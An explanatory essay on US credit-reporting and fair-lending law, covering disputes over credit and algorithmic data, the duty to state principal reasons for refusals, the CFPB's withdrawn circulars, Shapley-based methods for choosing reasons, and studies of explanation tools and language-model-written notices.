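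Under the test, a consumer can lose even after submitting evidence of identity theft. Robbin Ward's daughter used his driver's license and Social Security number to rent an apartment in Texas, then fell behind on the rent. A debt collector reported the debt as his. Ward disputed it with an identity theft report and evidence that he lived and worked in Colorado, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Tenth Circuit threw out the award on 20 July 2026. Judge Tymkovich (2026), in *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc*, reasoned that the collector would have had to take Ward's word that he had no part in the scheme.

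An unsettled point of law had blocked Mader's claim, but Ward's depended on a question of fact, whether he knew about the lease, and a jury had heard the evidence. Trial courts have ruled similarly. According to Orrick's *Court dismisses FCRA claims, finds signature dispute not ‘readily verifiable’* (2026), a federal judge in South Carolina dismissed the claims of a man who said that a car dealer had forged his signature, although he had sent the agencies a handwriting expert's report. The ruling came in April 2026.

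In Denver7's *Your credit report may be harder to fix*, Ward's lawyer, Matthew Osborne, objects that the test appears nowhere in the statute. The Act does mention verification, but in the consumer's favor, because companies must correct, delete or stop reporting information they cannot verify. Ward relied on this wording, but the court said it applies when the furnisher itself concludes that it can't verify the information, and this collector had concluded that the debt was right. The court's answer is consistent, but it gives furnishers a reason to be confident in their own information.

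### Three statements under the test

The test suits a statement like "30 days late in March" because a clerk can compare the due date in the contract with the payment date in the bank's records. The dispute gets harder only if A denies owing the debt at all, as Ward did.

A report that gives a job applicant a match score of 2 out of 5 can be wrong in three ways. The system may have calculated 3, and the score was copied incorrectly into the report. The system may have misread the applicant's years of experience, which the vendor can check by correcting the number and running the model again, if it has kept the same version. Or the applicant would in fact do the job well, which nobody can verify because the employer never hired them. The dictionary's phrase "some standard or model" helps with the first two errors, since a score can fail to conform to the vendor's own formula.

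Unlike the score, the label "introvert" reads as a fact about the person, but usually no record supports it. Wu and colleagues cite a similar example from the FTC, in which a data broker infers an interest in boating from a boating license. It is easy to check whether someone has the license, but not whether they are interested in boating. An applicant could show that the label belonged to another person's profile, but a letter from ten friends saying the applicant is outgoing would probably fail the test, because the agency would have to decide whom to believe.

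Read literally, the deletion rule would require an agency to delete an inference such as "introvert" after a dispute because the agency cannot verify it. But if the agency refuses, the verifiability test may prevent the applicant from winning a lawsuit, also because the label cannot be verified.

### A's five correction attempts

Suppose each of A's five inputs contains an error. The credit bureau file shows a payment as 30 days late in March, but A made it on time. A disputes the entry, and the bureau has to correct or delete it if the furnisher cannot support it. The bureau will tell the lender about the change if A asks, but the Act does not require the lender to reconsider the loan, so A may have to apply again.

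A's rent has been mislabeled as transfers to a friend. If the aggregator added the label, is an agency and kept the data, A can see the label and dispute it with a copy of the lease. If the aggregator only relayed the bank's records and the lender added the label, A has no right to see or dispute it.

The lender's log has the wrong hour because the server used New York time for an application from Honolulu. A's address and the time stamp would show the error, which may be the easiest of the five to verify. But the log is first-party data, so A can only ask the lender to look again.

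If a vendor that counts as an agency sold the lender a record listing the wrong college for A, A can dispute it and the college can confirm the truth. But the Act offers A no way to dispute the relevance of a rating of the college, such as its former students' default rate, which may be accurate without indicating whether A repays debts.

The web search summary attributes a stranger's bankruptcy to A, who can dispute this only if a screening firm sold the summary. The court file would then help, because it will show the stranger's address and part of that person's Social Security number. Deleting the sentence may not be enough, because the Act requires procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing, and a model that searches the web again will find the same page. The firm would need a list of pages to exclude for A.

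| Input | Can A see it? | Can A dispute it? | Can A have it deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Credit bureau file | Yes; scores only on separate request | Yes | Yes, if wrong, unverifiable or too old |
| (b) Bank data, from an aggregator that is an agency | Yes, if it kept the data | Yes, including labels | Yes, on the same terms |
| (b) Bank data, from an aggregator that is not | No | No | No |
| (c) Device and hour | No | No | No |
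| (d) College, typed by A | No | No | No |
| (d) College, from a vendor that is an agency | Name yes, rating doubtful | Name yes, relevance no | Name, if wrong |
| (e) Summary by the lender's own system | No | No | No |
| (e) Summary by a screening firm | Yes, if it kept the summary | Facts yes, opinions doubtful | Facts, if wrong or unverifiable |

Privacy law outside the FCRA may help A where the table's answer is "no", and European law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions.

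### Whether people should be able to dispute a prediction

There is a serious argument against extending the right of dispute to scores and labels. A prediction is a judgment, and a right to dispute predictions would let people contest a lender's judgment as well as the facts it uses. Suppose a score puts an applicant in a group of whom 10% default. If the applicant would have repaid, the score was not wrong, because 90% of that group do repay. Only the results for many borrowers can show whether the score is any good.

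Applying the current deletion rule to predictions would make matters worse. Agencies cannot verify a forecast about a loan that nobody made, so they would have to delete every disputed score. Only people with low scores would dispute them, so lenders would soon treat a missing score as a bad one, which would hurt people who have no score for innocent reasons.

Congress seems to have shared some of this concern. An agency that sells credit scores developed by another company does not have to process disputes about them. It only has to tell the consumer how to contact the developer. Courts have been reluctant to make credit bureaus settle legal disputes for a similar reason. But Mader could go back to the bankruptcy court, as the Second Circuit pointed out, whereas an applicant with a low match score has no court or office to go to.

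The argument is much weaker against a narrower right to see the facts that went into a score, correct them and have the vendor run the model again. The vendor would keep its formula and its judgment, and A would be scored on the right number of years. That right would depend on the vendor saving the inputs and the model version. It would do little about "introvert", where the facts may all be correct and the person objects to the conclusion. The old rule for interviews is a better guide for such labels, because it makes the agency find support for a statement before selling it.

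## Telling an applicant why credit was refused

A can dispute an error only after learning which data affected the decision, and at first only the lender knows that. Two federal laws, the FCRA and ECOA, require the lender to give A some information about the refusal. The FCRA disclosures depend on where the data came from, while ECOA's statement of reasons covers every input, whoever supplied it.

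### Two duties for one refusal

Under the FCRA, a lender that refuses an applicant credit wholly or partly because of a consumer report must name the agency that supplied the report and give its contact details. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The applicant therefore has to ask the lender for the reasons, but the FCRA does not require the lender to give any.

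When the information came from an outside source that is not an agency, A has only the weaker right to ask about it in writing, within sixty days. The statute calls A's letter a request "for the reasons for such adverse action", but the lender only has to disclose "the nature of the information" in reply. The Act does not specify how much detail that requires, so a lender that relied on the web search summary could argue that "public web pages about you" is enough.

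Neither FCRA rule covers what A typed into the form or what the lender recorded itself. ECOA fills that gap for lending.

| | FCRA, consumer report | FCRA, other outside information | ECOA and Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the notice | Anyone who takes adverse action because of the report | A lender that refuses personal credit or charges more for it | Any lender that takes adverse action |
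| Inputs in A's case | (a), and (b) or (d) if the supplier is an agency | (e), and (b) or (d) if an outside supplier is not an agency | All five |
| What A receives at once | The agency's name, and any credit score with its key factors | Notice of the right to ask | The principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |
| What A can get by asking | A free copy of the report | The nature of the information | The principal reasons |

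Lenders often send one letter to meet both laws, and the two disclosures are easy to confuse. The CFPB warns in its commentary that telling applicants about a credit report does not satisfy ECOA, and neither does listing the key factors behind a score. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused for another reason. If a short credit history lowered A's score and the lender refused A because of the hour A applied, the letter has to mention both.

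Applicants who accept a worse offer may get no reasons. Under Regulation B, a counteroffer is not adverse action if the applicant accepts it. Suppose A asks for a loan at 10% interest, the lender offers 18%, and A accepts. The FCRA requires a notice if a consumer report led to the higher rate and the terms are materially less favorable than those a substantial share of the lender's customers get. If information from another outside source raised the rate, A can ask the lender for the nature of that information. If only A's device and the hour of the application raised it, neither law requires the lender to tell A anything.

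### What counts as a principal reason

The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn what was wrong with their credit and to correct lenders' mistakes. Its examples of useful reasons, all of which an applicant would recognize at once, were a short time living in the area, a recent change of job and an over-extended financial situation.

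Regulation B turns this into a duty to give specific, principal reasons. It rules out two stock answers, that the lender followed its internal policies and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official comments on the rule add several requirements:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
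- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

Lenders can still leave out how or why a factor counted, but they must disclose every principal reason. The commentary's remark that more than four reasons are unlikely to help is only advice, so a lender with five principal reasons should list all five. Whether a model with thousands of features has any principal reasons depends on how the lender ranks the features, and the commentary accepts more than one method.

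Under another comment, a lender that combines a score with human judgment must take its reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If A passes the score and a loan officer then refuses A after reading the web summary, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same facts. If A's score falls in a gray band and the officer then refuses A, the reasons must come from both stages.

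This comment assumes the stages are separate. A lender might instead give a language model the credit file, the score and the web pages together and ask for a recommendation. A would then have failed one combined assessment, and the comment doesn't explain how to work out which part to report.

### A sample list that lenders treated as complete

In the 1980s the sample notice listed 19 reasons and a line for "Other". Today's version, in CFPB Appendix C, lists 23, all of which concern the application, the applicant's job, income or home, a record of debts, or the collateral. A separate sample for lenders that use credit scoring gives "Type of occupation" as an example, which is about the furthest any reason on the forms is from the traditional file.

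In an early case, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit considered a stock reason for refusing credit that did not fit the facts. Terry Fischl had applied in 1980 to borrow $12,000 toward a $15,000 BMW. GMAC, General Motors' finance company, obtained his credit report. Its credit supervisor decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and too limited, and that he had no record of sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage, but GMAC's system did not count mortgage payments.

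GMAC's letter gave "credit references are insufficient" as the reason and marked the section on outside information "disclosure inapplicable". The credit report wrongly listed one of Fischl's two current jobs as a past job, and an account in good standing at Sears as an inquiry. Fischl soon borrowed the same amount from a local bank at a lower rate, and sued GMAC.

The trial court ruled for GMAC because its stated reason resembled a line on the Federal Reserve's sample list, which then read "insufficient credit references". The Fifth Circuit reversed. It thought the Federal Reserve's phrase suggested too few references and GMAC's suggested poor ones, which is a fine distinction to draw from word order. Its stronger reason was that Fischl could not tell from either phrase what had happened. A GMAC employee admitted at trial that GMAC's phrase could cover "many things". If the letter had mentioned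 the lack of large monthly payments, Fischl could have pointed to his mortgage. GMAC gave him fuller reasons by telephone, but the court held that this did not cure the written notice.

The Fifth Circuit also held that GMAC had broken the FCRA, because a lender must name the credit reporting agency whenever it bases a refusal on the agency's report, even a favorable one. The trial judge had reasoned that nothing in the report was adverse and that GMAC had refused Fischl because of what the report lacked. The FCRA claim would be harder to bring today because most courts have read a 2003 amendment as ending private suits over FCRA notices, though private suits under ECOA remain available.

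Three years later a federal trial court in Missouri refused to follow *Fischl*. In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), a store's scoring system had rejected Sara Higgins's application for a store card. When she asked why, the store gave three reasons: "credit bureau/delinquent history", "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". Higgins argued that she could not have known that the system scored applicants with a checking account higher than those with only savings, or that it scored her lower for having no major bank card or gas card. Judge Limbaugh called it a close question and ruled for the store, because its reasons were about as specific as the ones on the sample list. He added that without the Federal Reserve's regulations he would probably have found a violation.

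*Higgins* shows how a court can treat an illustrative list as a closed one. The judge compared the store's reasons with the list instead of asking whether they were specific, as the statute requires. He had better support when he criticized the Fifth Circuit for expecting lenders to explain in what way references were insufficient, since the Federal Reserve's guidance said they need not explain how or why a factor counted. The sample list now has separate lines for an insufficient number of credit references and an unacceptable type of reference, a change that would have helped Fischl.

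### The CFPB's two circulars

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to newer models. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify the reasons for a refusal, because a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense. In a footnote, the agency noted that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it. The lender has to be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible for the least transparent models.

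The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) took up the sample list. It restated the comment that a lender may not simply check the closest reason, and added that a reason can fail by being too broad. It gave two examples:

- An algorithm refuses an applicant because of the applicant's profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably fail, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future earnings.
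- A lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably fail, and the lender would probably have to name details such as the type of establishment or the goods.

The shopping example had a precedent in 2008, when the FTC alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit lines for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

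The profession example follows easily from older rules, and the scoring form's own "Type of occupation" line would have been much closer to the truth. The shopping example is more debatable, because a lender could argue that "purchasing history" is the factor and that the kind of shop only explains how it counted, which the commentary lets lenders omit. *Higgins* somewhat supports that argument, since "type of bank accounts" was just as general.

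The CFPB has the better reading where the model scores kinds of shops separately, because the kind of shop is then the factor that the lender scored, and the comments require an accurate description of it. Similarly, under the guidance on the sample forms, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" because "insufficient credit references" is too broad. But the description needs only as much detail as the model uses. If the model adds up all of A's spending without regard to the shop, "total monthly spending" is accurate.

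### What binds lenders since the withdrawal

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it explained that it now wanted guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce compliance burdens. Its other reasons were that it was cutting back enforcement and that nobody had relied on the documents in a way that required keeping them. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would continue to review the documents. In the meantime, it did not intend to prioritize action against companies that departed from the guidance.

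NCLC (2025) points out that the withdrawal left the statutes, the regulations and their official interpretations unchanged, and argues that the reasoning in the withdrawn documents is as persuasive as before. Its claim that the notice criticized no specific interpretation isn't quite right, because the notice singled out a 2023 opinion on fees for account information and said that "many" documents went beyond the statutes. But the notice made no particular objection to either circular on refusal notices.

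| Requirement | Where it comes from | Position since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Give specific reasons | ECOA | In force |
| Give the principal reasons; a failing score is not a reason | Regulation B | In force |
| Describe the factors accurately and omit no principal reason | Official comments | In force |
| Do not just check the closest reason | Official guidance on the sample forms | In force |
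| A complex model is no excuse | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn, but the statute has no exception for complex models |
| "Purchasing history" is usually too broad | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn; a court would have to decide from the rule and comments |

The circulars were general statements of policy and never bound lenders, so A's legal rights are the same as before the withdrawal. Enforcement will probably be weaker, because a lender that sends vague notices now has less to fear from the CFPB. Applicants can still sue, and states can still act. Two months after the withdrawal, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest, whose staff had allegedly given inaccurate reasons for refusals.

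The CFPB's 2026 changes to Regulation B, summarized in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), left the notice duty in place. The agency also seems to have said that lenders who use proprietary or machine-learning models must still meet their disclosure duties, according to NMP's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), an article of 9 July in a mortgage trade magazine. That would restore the main conclusion of the 2022 circular.

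Lenders that accept this duty still face a technical problem. The law requires the stated reasons to reflect what the model did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted tests of whether an explanation does this can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Three versions of A's notice

Suppose that bank data led to A's refusal. The aggregator labeled A's rent payments as transfers, and the model marked A down for sending large sums to another person every month. The lender's staff look for a suitable line on the sample form and send this:

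> Principal reason: Excessive obligations in relation to income.

This notice fails. The model did not compare A's obligations with A's income, so the line describes a factor that the lender never scored. It would also mislead A, who might pay off a credit card before applying again and get the same result. The lender has to use the "Other" line or change the form:

> Principal reason: Large monthly transfers to another person, shown in your bank transactions from the past twelve months.

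This version complies. A will probably recognize the rent payments and can send the lender a copy of the lease. The lender does not have to reconsider, but it has a commercial reason to, since it has turned away a tenant who pays the rent every month. ECOA does not require the phrase "shown in your bank transactions", because a statement of reasons need not identify the source of a fact. Without the phrase, A might order a credit report and find no transfers there.

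Now suppose that the hour was the principal reason:

> Principal reason: Time of application.

This notice probably complies too, since it names the factor that the model scored, but A learns almost nothing from it. A applied from Honolulu at nine in the evening, and would have seen the mistake at once if the notice had read "application submitted at 2 a.m." Applicants already know their own length of residence, but A has never seen the log, so the notice needs to include the recorded value.

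The comments require a lender to disclose a principal reason, with no exception for factors that people could manipulate. Lenders can object that a fuller notice would teach applicants to apply at noon, and the hour would then stop predicting anything, which would be a real loss to the lender. But this objection also counts against using the hour. The Senate committee wanted refused applicants to learn how their credit was deficient, and telling them to apply at noon instead of two in the morning would only teach them how to pass the lender's test.

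The web search summary raises a different problem. If a stranger's bankruptcy was the main reason for refusing A, the lender can check "Bankruptcy" on the printed list, which accurately names the factor. A has never been bankrupt and will know that something is wrong. But A will probably look first in the credit bureau's file and find nothing, because the bankruptcy came from a web page. The lender's letter should also tell A about the right to ask for the nature of outside information. A helpful reply would identify the page, but if the lender replies only "public web pages", A will have to search for the mistake.

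If the aggregator is a consumer reporting agency, the lender must name it in the letter and tell A about the right to a free copy of the report and the right to dispute it. If the aggregator is another kind of outside source, the lender only has to mention A's right to ask about the information. Courts have not settled the aggregator's status, so a careful lender would give the fuller notice, which adds only one more name and address to the letter.

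### Employers owe no statement of reasons

Suppose an employer rejects A for a job based on the same five inputs. ECOA covers only creditors, as the CFPB noted in its 2023 circular, so it gives A no right to the principal reasons for the rejection. No other federal statute gives private-sector job applicants a comparable right.

The FCRA's notice rules apply to employers only if they used a consumer report. The employer must then give A a copy before rejecting them and name the agency afterward. The duty to disclose a score won't help A much, because it covers only scores that predict credit behavior. If a hiring vendor such as Eightfold turned out to be an agency, an employer could name the vendor without telling A the match score or what had lowered it.

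A's right to ask about other outside information also applies only to credit. Neither law requires an employer to notify A if the employer's own staff run a web search on A, read about the stranger's bankruptcy and reject A. The employer may have to give a reason if A sues for discrimination, but A would need grounds to sue without knowing about the search.

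## Choosing the principal reasons when the model is complex

To state accurate reasons, a lender has to work out which factors counted most against the applicant. With a scorecard, the lender can do this by subtraction alone. A model that combines thousands of features requires a longer procedure, and two reasonable procedures can lead to different reasons in A's letter.

### The commentary's two example methods

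For lenders that use credit scoring, the CFPB's official commentary describes two ways to select reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The first method uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants. A lender may also use any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either.

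Suppose A scores 45 points on a three-factor scorecard with a pass mark of 70:

| Factor | A's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Utilization (share of credit limits in use) | 20 | 24 | 4 | 35 | 15 |
| Recent inquiries (lenders' requests for A's file) | 15 | 25 | 10 | 27 | 12 |

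If the lender gives one reason, the first method selects length of credit history and the second selects utilization. The application and the scorecard are the same in both cases, and the lender may use either method.

Both methods also require a separate number of points for each factor. If the effect of utilization depends on how long A has had credit, the model doesn't produce that number, so the lender has to construct one before it can compare the factors.

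### From a score to a short list

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a procedure for such models. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. It has four steps:

1. The lender picks a reference applicant, a real or constructed profile that the model would approve.
2. It groups features that measure much the same thing into factors that a person would recognize, such as late payments.
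3. It measures the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's, and credits each factor with a share of it.
4. It ranks the shares and puts the largest few in the notice.

The score here is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's predicted probability of default. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.39. Higher log-odds mean more risk.

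The third step is easy when each factor has its own separate effect. The lender switches one factor from the reference's value to the applicant's and records the change. When factors interact, the change depends on which other factors the lender has already switched. Baseline Shapley deals with this by averaging over every possible order of switching. It adapts a calculation that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among the players. The share of factor *k* is

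$$E_k = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where:

- *K* is the set of all factors, and |*K*| is how many there are;
- *S* is any group of factors that leaves out *k*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is how many it contains;
- *v*(*S*) is the log-odds that the model gives to a hybrid profile, which has the applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference's values for the rest;
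- *S* ∪ {*k*} is the same group with *k* added;
- the exclamation mark is a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1;
- the sum runs over every possible group *S*.

The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*. The shares always add up to the gap between the applicant and the reference.

For |*K*| factors, the lender has to run the model on 2 to the power |*K*| profiles. Twenty factors need about a million runs, which Nair and colleagues consider practical. The 2,304 features that A's lender computed from bank transactions are far too many for this, so that lender has to group them or use an approximation.

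Nair and colleagues tried the method on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, with a neural network that used ten features. One refused applicant had a predicted default probability of 85.8%. Three of the four features with the largest shares were different measures of late payment, so a letter listing all four would have given nearly the same reason three times. After the researchers grouped those features, late payments accounted for 75.7% of the gap and the age of the applicant's credit for 30.2%. Shares can add up to more than 100% when other factors count in the applicant's favor.

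The reference applicant in that illustration had a default probability of 1.6%, although the model approved applicants with probabilities up to 25%. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval line suits a refusal notice better, because the notice has to explain why this application fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, as does the first example method in the commentary. The commentary's second method compares the applicant with all applicants.

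### When two factors only matter together

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to show a weakness in the third step. A short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency, meaning missed payments, adds 3 by itself, and recent inquiries add 2.5.

Utilization comes before credit history in half of all possible orders, and switching to the short history then adds 4. In the other half, it adds nothing. Credit history's average contribution is therefore 2, and utilization's is also 2 by the same reasoning.

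| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the joint pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting delinquency or inquiries would. If a bank had misreported the applicant's utilization, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

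The last column counts the joint effect twice, so its total exceeds the true gap of 9.5, although its ranking seems more useful. The one-at-a-time method can also miss a joint effect entirely. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and the applicant is bad on both. Correcting one factor leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes none of it to either factor, even though it affected the decision. Shapley values attribute half of the penalty to each factor.

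The example therefore doesn't show that a lender using Shapley shares breaks the law. Neither ECOA nor Regulation B specifies how to divide a joint effect, and a notice doesn't have to state how much each factor counted. "Principal" could mean the factors with the largest share of the gap, or the ones that would have helped the applicant most if corrected. The Senate committee wanted applicants to learn from refusals and catch errors, which favors the second meaning, but it was thinking of decisions in which both meanings usually pointed to the same factors.

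A careful lender can avoid much of the problem. Here it could name all four factors, since the law does not limit it to two. With more factors, it could rank them by Shapley share and then add any factor whose correction alone would have led to approval.

The second step, grouping, can also change the result. If the lender had treated credit history and utilization as one factor, that factor would have had a share of 4 and ranked first.

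### An earlier critique of short lists of reasons

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, had already objected to the idea that a short list of features explains a decision. They compared principal reasons, which mainly justify a decision, with counterfactual explanations, which give applicants advice by describing a change that would have reversed it, such as $5,000 more income. In their view, the usefulness of both depends on assumptions that lenders rarely examine.

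One assumption behind choosing principal reasons is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. But an applicant who learns that their income was too low might take a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment to zero. If the model also uses length of employment and the notice didn't mention it, the lender may refuse the applicant again.

Lenders also need a common scale to compare features, and they usually take it from their own data. A year in a job might equal $5,000 of income on one lender's scale and $10,000 on another's, so the two could give the same person different reasons. Advice that makes sense for getting a loan may also be bad for other parts of someone's life, for instance if it discourages them from moving to a job with better health insurance.

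Finally, the model may change before the applicant applies again, or its response to a feature may change direction as the feature increases. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favors people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. A notice giving "length of employment" as the reason for denial would be accurate, but a worker with six years would probably think their time in the job was too short.

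Much of this critique applies more to counterfactuals than to US refusal notices, which don't promise that fixing the listed factors will lead to approval. The objection about power applies to both, because the lender has to choose the reference, the scale and the groups, and its interests differ from the applicant's. Barocas and colleagues wanted the law to make lenders disclose how they generate their explanations. Regulation B still doesn't require this, so A cannot tell whether the lender compared A with people who barely passed or with everybody.

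### The same steps with unlisted data

An approved applicant's utilization is a sensible reference for A's utilization, but some of A's other inputs have no obvious reference. For example, if two approved applicants applied at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., a program that averages 23 and 1 will give noon as the typical hour. Comparing A with real approved applicants, one at a time, avoids that mistake.

This method doesn't help much with the web search summary. The lender could replace A's summary with an approved applicant's, but that text describes another person's jobs, town and family, and any of these might change the score. It could use a blank page, but the model might treat a person with no web presence as suspicious. Deleting only the sentence about the bankruptcy is the most informative comparison, but the lender must already suspect that the sentence matters.

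The ranking of reasons depends on how the lender groups the data. The lender sorted A's bank transactions into 64 categories. Suppose these account for 60% of the gap, spread evenly, and the number of inquiries in the credit bureau file accounts for 10%. If the lender treats each category as a factor, each has a share below 1%, and inquiries rank first. If it puts all 64 into one factor called "cash flow", that factor ranks first, but A learns almost nothing from it. The lender needs groups of intermediate size, such as transfers to other people, and should choose them before it sees which grouping gives the more convenient reasons.

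A large share for a group also doesn't show what was wrong within it. "Rent and transfers" could count against A because the payments were too large or because they were irregular, so the lender has to repeat the comparison within the group.

Baseline Shapley runs the model on profiles that mix A's features with the reference's, and some of these profiles describe people who couldn't exist. If the lender switches A's income to the reference's but keeps A's spending, the result may be a person who spends three times what they earn. Nair and colleagues warn that a model is unreliable on combinations far outside its data. Grouping features that move together reduces the problem, but it is hard to choose the groups when there are thousands of loosely related features.

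A cannot change which college A attended. A method that looks for the easiest change would therefore skip the college, and A might conclude that the refusal depended on things within A's control. Barocas and colleagues point out that a list of principal reasons may need to include features that people cannot change. Under the commentary, too, a lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if A can do nothing about it.

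### Tests of explanation tools

FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), first published in April 2022, is an early comparison of the software that lenders can buy for this work. Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford worked on the study, which covered tools from seven technology companies, including Fiddler and Zest AI, and several open-source ones. The team tested the tools' fidelity and consistency, in part by checking whether different tools gave the same answers about the same underwriting models. Agreement between tools is weak evidence of accuracy, because two tools that use the same reference applicant may agree when another reference would have produced a different reason.

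Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the reference matters. Sudjianto had also worked on the Wells Fargo method. They simulated credit records, so they knew each person's true risk, and trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. They ran this experiment five times, each time using 300,000 records and explaining 400 refusals.

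The researchers compared each refused applicant with two reference sets, each made up of 50 people who had narrowly passed. One set was random, and the other contained the people whom the model's trees treated most like the applicant. Switching from the random set to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing the model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed the leading reason for 6.8%.

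One applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random sample, delinquency contributed 1.87 to the gap in log-odds and credit card use contributed −0.07. When the applicant was compared with similar applicants, all of whom had also missed payments, delinquency contributed 0.61 and card use 1.14. The researchers chose this case because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large. Both comparisons used people who had narrowly passed, so the commentary's first method gives little help in choosing between them.

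The paper's main subject is a different measure, conditional weight of evidence, which is the change in the log-odds of default from learning one characteristic when everything else in the record is already known. If people with A's other characteristics default 10% of the time, and adding A's card use raises the estimate to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 and the evidence is the logarithm of that, 0.81. In the simulation, the best estimates of this measure usually had the correct sign. For the age of a credit file, they had the correct sign in 99% of the cases where the effect was sizable, compared with 28% for the traditional measure, which assigns one value to each age band regardless of the rest of the record. The simulation deliberately made the effect of age depend on card use, so this gap may be larger than in real lending.

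Sudjianto and Burakov state that their measure is not an adverse action reason, and the law supports them. The measure estimates what a characteristic reveals about default risk, while a refusal notice has to describe what the lender's system scored. A lender could use the measure to find factors its model treats oddly, but would still have to take the reasons for refusal from the model.

Even a test of whether the reasons match the model depends on a choice. Two of the tests that Shanklin and colleagues discuss ask opposite questions. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the tester removes the named factors, and sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when the tester keeps only those. Applied to the log-odds in their four-factor example, the tests disagree about which of two notices is better:

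| The notice names | Fall after removing these factors | Left after keeping only these factors |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and short credit history | 7 | 3 |

The second notice scores higher on comprehensiveness, and the first scores higher on sufficiency. A high score on one test is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, unless the lender also explains why that test suits a refusal notice.

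### Letters written by a language model

Some lenders may want a language model to turn the list of shares into readable prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how well five models do this. They trained conventional prediction models on four public datasets, one with 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavorable prediction and used SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley's method, to find the three most important features for each person. The language models wrote explanations from those features, their shares and the person's profile. A sixth model then extracted the statements in each explanation so that the researchers could compare them with the SHAP results. In a manual check of 100 extractions, 94 contained no error.

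| Language model | Direction of effect correct, loan data | Direction correct, all data | Order of importance correct, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most mistakes about direction involved giving something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In the German data, having no checking account and having a credit history labeled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favor, but GPT-4o mini never described either effect correctly. It also tended to put the checking account first whatever its real rank, so it named the most important feature correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men.

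The more expensive models made fewer errors, so newer ones may do better. But a letter that lists a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal breaks the requirement to describe factors accurately, and the applicant has no way to notice. The models also cited information that the prediction had not used. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9% of its explanations for students in poor health and 1.8% of those for other students, although the prompt stated that the prediction model had not used it. Changing only a student's health label to "bad" raised the share of explanations that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. If a lender gives an applicant's age or sex to the language model that writes its letters, a letter could tell the applicant that these affected the decision even if they did not.

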